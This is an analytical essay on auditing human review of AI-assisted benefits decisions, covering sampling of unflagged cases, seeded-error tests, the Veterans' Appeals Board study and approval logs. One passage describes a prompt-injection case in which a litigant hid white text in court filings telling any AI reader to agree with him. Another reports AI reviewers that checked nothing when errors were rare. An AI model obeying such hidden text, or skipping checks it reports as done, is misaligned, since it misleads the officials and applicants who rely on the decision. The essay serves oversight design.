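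Green concludes that an agency should have to justify the tool and show that the proposed oversight works before it uses either. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, took a similar position on the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. It called for testing human oversight and argued that nobody should rely on oversight that fails the tests.

The SNAP trial and the Joint Research Centre's experiment support the third step. In the SNAP trial, caseworkers using the best chatbots were about 20 percentage points less accurate than the chatbots alone. But these caseworkers answered only half of the questions correctly by themselves, so an agency could conclude that it needs reviewers who know the subject.

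The third step is too strong if it means that people can't do the job at all. Human checking removed most serious errors from speech-recognition notes. The Parliament Magazine's article is critical of oversight, but it mentions British child welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. Reviewers seem to do better when errors are visible or when they have information that the software lacks. For example, an official who has met Joan Pell and her nephew would spot the omission immediately.

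None of the experiments tests the fourth step, because it concerns how institutions behave. The rules provide some evidence for it. For instance, Japan's assessment sheet gives minor uses of AI a lower risk rating because of a planned check that nobody has tested.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that, besides finding errors, review is meant to give the public somebody who must answer for the decision and to give the person affected somebody to appeal to.

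The reply about accountability is only half convincing. An applicant or a judge can usefully question an official who signed a refusal, but not a language model. But an official who catches one error in four will also have to answer for three she was unlikely to find. The senior official who approved the tool and set her caseload should answer for those. Accountability also doesn't satisfy the AI Act by itself. *Better together*, a legal article on fairness and oversight, interprets Article 14 as giving overseers the task of understanding and responding to anomalies, potentially including unfair results. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that their system could discriminate, yet they followed it as much as others followed the fair system.

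The reply is much stronger on appeal, which these experiments hardly touch. Their participants had to find errors without any hint. When Joan Pell objects, she tells the reviewer that her nephew lives with her, so the reviewer has one fact to check. Errors are also more common among contested decisions. In the earlier example of 10,000 automated refusals, 5% of all refusals were wrong, compared with 25% of those that people contested. If the prevalence effect applies to text, it should do the least damage on appeal. The AI's recommendation can still sway the appeal reviewer, so she should see the applicant's objection and the original documents before the recommendation.

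Green's argument is therefore a good reason to stop treating a planned review as proof that a tool is safe, but it does not justify abolishing review. An agency should still have a person review refusals and appeals. Until it has measured how many of the tool's mistakes its own reviewers catch, it should decide whether to approve the tool on the assumption that they will miss most of them.

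## Auditing the triggers and the reviewers

To find out how many AI mistakes get past its officials, an agency has to check whether the trigger fired when it should have and whether the review then changed what needed changing. In the earlier example of 1,000 benefit cases, 26 errors got through. The trigger never flagged ten of them, and reviewers missed the other 16. The agency needs both counts to decide whether to lower the trigger's threshold, which could help only with the ten, or lengthen reviews, which could help only with the 16.

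### Checking the cases nobody flagged

The only way to find the ten unflagged errors is to read some of the 865 cases that the trigger let through. Germany's tax law already makes random selection of cases for review a condition of using a risk filter. About 1.2% of the 865 cases are wrong, so a small sample will probably contain no errors. If *p* is the share of wrong cases, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases includes at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

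| Unflagged cases checked | Chance of meeting at least one error | Highest plausible error rate if all are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44% | 6% |
| 100 | 69% | 3% |
| 260 | 95% | 1.2% |
| 600 | 99.9% | 0.5% |

The last column comes from a rule of thumb. If a sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. An office that checks 100 unflagged cases and finds no errors can't conclude that its trigger misses nothing, because up to 3% of the unflagged cases, or 26 of the 865, could still be wrong.

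The office should draw the sample over many days, because errors cluster. A scanner that garbles handwriting for one week could spoil 30 files, and a sample from any other week would contain none of them.

At 12 minutes a case, checking 260 cases takes 52 hours, nearly twice the 27 hours the office spends on flagged cases. If it handles 1,000 cases a month, it could instead check 22 a month, which takes less than four and a half hours. But it would then need a year to reach 260, and the supplier may replace the model in the meantime. The office should check more cases for a few weeks after each replacement.

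These figures assume that the checkers find every error in the sample. If they catch only 60%, the office needs about 430 cases for the same 95% chance, and a sample of 260 in which they find no errors puts the error rate below 1.9% rather than 1.2%.

A simple random sample also contains few people from rare groups. If 2% of applicants care for a relative's child, 260 cases will include about five such applicants. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes the same problem in a test of automated graders, where a sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The office should draw extra cases from rare groups and give them less weight when it calculates the overall error rate.

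An office can also use spot checks to adjust the trigger itself. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending every output below a confidence threshold to an expert and spot-checking the rest at a fixed rate, such as one in 20. The office chooses what share of all errors may escape review, for example 20%. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold a lot, because it probably stands for 19 others that nobody saw. An error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. With these settings, one error found in a spot check raises the threshold as much as 75 errors among the low-confidence outputs would lower it.

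Conformal thresholds can fail when new cases differ from old ones, but this method's guarantee holds whatever the cases look like. The guarantee assumes that the expert corrects every error she sees, and it is loose until the office has seen many errors. The gap between the target and the actual share of escaped errors is at most (1/η + 1/γ)/*n*, where η sets the size of the threshold's steps, γ is the spot-check rate and *n* is the expected number of errors. With η at 0.01 and γ at 0.05, the office needs 2,400 errors to guarantee a gap of at most five percentage points, or 48,000 cases at 50 errors per 1,000. The method may do better in practice, but Gibbs and colleagues tested it on tasks such as screening harmful requests and labelling data, which are quicker to check than a benefits file.

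*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food assistance, suggests how much it helps to keep checking unflagged cases. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target if officials reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if ordinary review continued as well. Even when the AI flagged all of those errors, ordinary review raised the number from 21 to 27. The simulation assumed that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they receive, whereas the physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught at most a third of the errors.

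### Two offices with the same override rate

Singapore's framework treats a low override rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but a low rate can also mean that the model is good. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 outputs and change 20, an override rate of 2%. Each office then plants 50 known mistakes, called seeded errors, among its cases.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs changed | 20 | 20 |
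| Seeded errors caught | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Estimated number of wrong outputs | 22 | 100 |
| Estimated errors missed | 2 | 80 |

Override statistics would not have distinguished Office A, which has an accurate model and attentive reviewers, from Office B, which has a bad model and reviewers who miss four errors in five.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) describes how staff in Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into groups. Many treated the computer's choice as final, while others sometimes adjusted it to meet the unemployed person's expectations. Those adjustments may have corrected bad results or done somebody a favour, and a count of overrides would not distinguish the two.

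*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking at the reasons for rejections and reading individual cases, as well as counting corrections. An office could have a second official read a sample of overrides and sort them into corrected mistakes, changes of wording, and correct results that the reviewer made worse. If 70 of 100 overrides only change the wording, the reviewers are mostly copy editing.

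### How to read a test with seeded errors

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors. Their observed catch rate is 60%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 74%.

Even this rough figure lets the office estimate how many wrong outputs reviewers received and missed, which it can't do from its override log alone. In the running example, reviewers correct 24 of the flagged outputs. If they catch 60% of errors, they probably received about 40 wrong outputs and missed 16. The ends of the interval give a range of 32 to 53 wrong outputs received.

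The estimated share of errors that reviewers catch depends on which errors are planted to test them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. An office could therefore raise or lower its measured catch rate by planting easier or harder errors.

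The fairest source of seeded errors is the office's own record of real errors found through appeals and random checks. The office should include omissions, which are hard to notice, and report the catch rate for them separately. This requires seeding more than 50 errors, because a rate based on only a few omissions is imprecise. If the office seeds ten omissions and reviewers catch six, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 26% to 88%.

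Seeding too many errors would distort the result, because reviewers who expect mistakes look harder. In *Counting the Bandages*, three in four AI reviewers checked nothing when the error rate was 2%. People may behave differently, but an office can avoid the problem by adding about four seeded errors a month to its 135 flagged cases. It would have nearly 50 seeded errors after a year, and reviewing them would take less than an hour a month.

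*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares tests like this with checklists. A checklist might include whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has had training. It is easy to apply, but an office can pass it even if its reviewers catch no errors. Empirical tests show whether overseers detect wrong outputs, but they require expertise, and their results may not apply to other kinds of work. It is also unclear how often to repeat them after a system update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an empirical test when the checklist result is unclear.

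This order seems wrong for benefits offices, because a checklist will nearly always give a clear result there. The office also knows the right answer to every test case it has planted, so its test needs much less expertise than a psychological study. The difficulties that Langer and colleagues describe are more serious for fairness, because people disagree about what a fair result is and nobody can plant an unfair result that every auditor would recognise.

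### Seeding without harming applicants

If an agency tests its reviewers with 50 deliberately wrong refusals and they catch 30, the 20 they approve could be sent to real people unless the agency takes further precautions.

Airports avoid this problem when they test baggage screeners. Their software projects a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag and tells the screener if she misses it. No real weapon gets through, because there was none in the bag. An agency can do much the same with letters and summaries:

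- It uses invented files, or closed cases with the names and details changed, whenever reviewers wouldn't notice the difference.
- If it has to use a pending case, it plants the error only in the copy on the reviewer's screen and leaves the applicant's file untouched.
- The software that sends letters and payments blocks every seeded item, whatever the reviewer decides.
- The reviewer learns about the error as soon as she has made her decision, and reviews the correct version the same day.
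- Urgent cases, such as evictions, are off limits.
- Someone outside the review team keeps the list of seeded errors and checks that none has reached an applicant or remained in a file.

Invented files are the best choice because they put no applicant at risk and the agency doesn't have to store false statements about a real person.

The agency should also protect officials by telling them in advance that it plants errors, though not where, and by being slow to judge individuals by the results. If one official catches two of four planted errors and another catches three, the difference is meaningless. Officials who fear punishment may hunt for planted errors or warn each other about them. They may also reject anything that looks odd, which delays correct decisions. The results are more useful for deciding whether the whole team has too many cases.

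*Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from the British data protection regulator (ICO), lists a harsher test as an option: "mystery shopping exercises", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. For example, if an official rejected the refusal in Joan Pell's case, the system might display a false note that Pell had confirmed by telephone that she lives alone. Unlike ordinary seeded errors, this tests whether the official stands by what she read in the file. The exercise belongs in training with invented files, because an official misled about a real applicant may carry the false fact into the final decision.

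Seeded errors can't reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought of. To find those, a second official has to review some of the same cases without seeing the AI output or the first official's decision. But if 5% of outputs are wrong, the second official would have to read about 1,000 cases to encounter 50 real errors, which takes 200 hours at 12 minutes each. An office has time for a few of these double reviews each month, mainly to find new kinds of errors to seed.

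### The review that changed nothing

The best evidence on whether an extra review improves decisions comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges decide disputes about veterans' benefits. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examined nearly 600,000 of the Board's cases from 2003 to 2016, none of which involved AI.

During those years, the Board randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for quality review. A team of full-time attorneys read each draft, and if they found a legal error, they wrote a memo so that the judge could correct it. The programme was meant to measure the Board's accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that the courts sent back. Because the selection was random, researchers could attribute any clear difference between the reviewed drafts and the rest to the review.

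They found that veterans appealed reviewed decisions about as often as the others, and that the courts sent back about as many. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019) reports that even when the reviewers had found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the courts sent the case back nearly three-quarters of the time. Veterans are more likely to appeal weak decisions, so this rate doesn't apply to all decisions, but it is still hard to reconcile with the 91% to 95% accuracy that the Board reported to Congress and the public.

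Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the review probably failed by design. Every error the attorneys recorded lowered the Board's accuracy rate, which affected its funding, so the Board counted errors very leniently. In the companion article *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress. David Ames, who had run the Board's quality review office, told Stanford News that some of its most talented attorneys had spent their time producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

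Several of these weaknesses remained years later, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), which presented the findings of the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress. The Board's attorneys looked only for "undebatable" errors, and they sent a judge a memo about one only if most of the team and its chief agreed. The judge could ignore the memo. The Board didn't track whether anyone corrected the errors before the decisions went out.

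The Board checked about 300 drafts a month, a large enough sample to estimate its accuracy to within five percentage points for each of its two appeal procedures. In 2022 it found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer procedure. From this, the auditors estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's decisions may have gone out with errors, unless judges had corrected them first. But a single official calculated the accuracy rates and nobody checked the work, and the Board had lost the original data for two of the four years the auditors examined.

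Board officials objected that the courts are a poor measure of its decisions. Most cases come back because the court considers the Board's explanation inadequate, a standard that no statute defines, and the court rarely reverses the result. A returned case is therefore not necessarily a wrong decision. But the objection doesn't explain the experiment's result, because the courts applied the same standard to reviewed and unreviewed decisions.

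An agency that audits its human reviewers could easily repeat the Board's mistake. If the managers who report the catch rate also choose the seeded errors, they have an incentive to plant obvious ones. An audit office or another outside body should choose the errors, and it should count one as caught only if the correction appears in the version the agency would have sent.

### What the log must hold

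Auditors can trace an error to the final version only if the agency has kept a record of each step. For Joan Pell's refusal, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Rule for refusals; conflicting income figures | Whether the right rules fired |
| Output version | Third draft of the letter, with the model version and instructions used | Which text the official reviewed |
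| What the reviewer saw | Summary and payslips opened, handwritten note not opened | Whether she could have found the nephew |
| Time taken | Four minutes for 40 pages | Whether she could have read the file |
| Change made, with the reason | None | Whether the review altered anything |
| Version sent | Fourth draft | Whether the approved text is the one that went out |

The ICO's toolkit calls for a log of every override and the reasons for it. The log has to cover approvals just as thoroughly, because every missed error is in an output that somebody approved.

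In this example, the official approved the third draft, but Joan Pell received the fourth. Hopkins argues in his GovInsider article that an approval should be tied to one version, so that any later change is visible. Software can do this with a hash, a short code calculated from the text, which changes if anyone alters even a comma. The agency stores the approved letter's code, and the mailing system blocks any letter whose code is different. Jarmak applies a similar rule to AI coding agents, treating a corrected draft as a new item that needs its own check.

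The third entry should also include the text that the model read, which may differ from what the official saw. Hopkins describes a Connecticut lawsuit in which a man hid tiny white text in his court filings, telling any AI system that read them to agree with him. The trick failed because the court wasn't using AI to decide the filing. In a benefits office that uses AI for decisions, an official could compare the page with the summary and never discover why the model recommended approval.

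A complete log doesn't prove that a reviewer can stop an action. Jarmak points out that a system can record a rejection and still let the action go ahead. An auditor can test this by rejecting a dummy payment and checking whether the software blocks it.

Such a log also monitors the officials, down to which pages they open. Agencies should restrict who can see the individual records and treat the recorded viewing times with caution, because an official may have left a file open while answering the telephone or read a printed copy.

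### What agencies publish

Outsiders rarely see these figures. Australia requires most federal agencies to publish a statement about how they use AI. For *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 173 agencies in November 2025 and found statements from 101. The median statement was 498 words long and required roughly a college reading level.

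About 92% of the statements described some kind of monitoring. Those from social services regularly included assurances that a human is involved. Services Australia, which pays the country's benefits, wrote that "final decisions or actions are made by a human". But the statements generally lacked detail on how the review works, such as what procedure reviewers follow or how often they intervene. Pan and colleagues studied only the published statements, so some agencies may have good figures that they haven't published.

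The statements also leave out most software that follows fixed rules, because agencies don't count it as AI. The tax office explicitly excludes such systems. The statements could therefore omit a fixed rule that decides which outputs get human review.

Agencies could fix this with a few more sentences. They should publish the events that trigger review, the share of cases that each one sends to an official, the error rate in a random sample of unflagged cases, and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. They should also give the sample size for each rate. Publishing "Our reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors" would be embarrassing, but an applicant would learn far more from it than from an assurance that a human made the decision.
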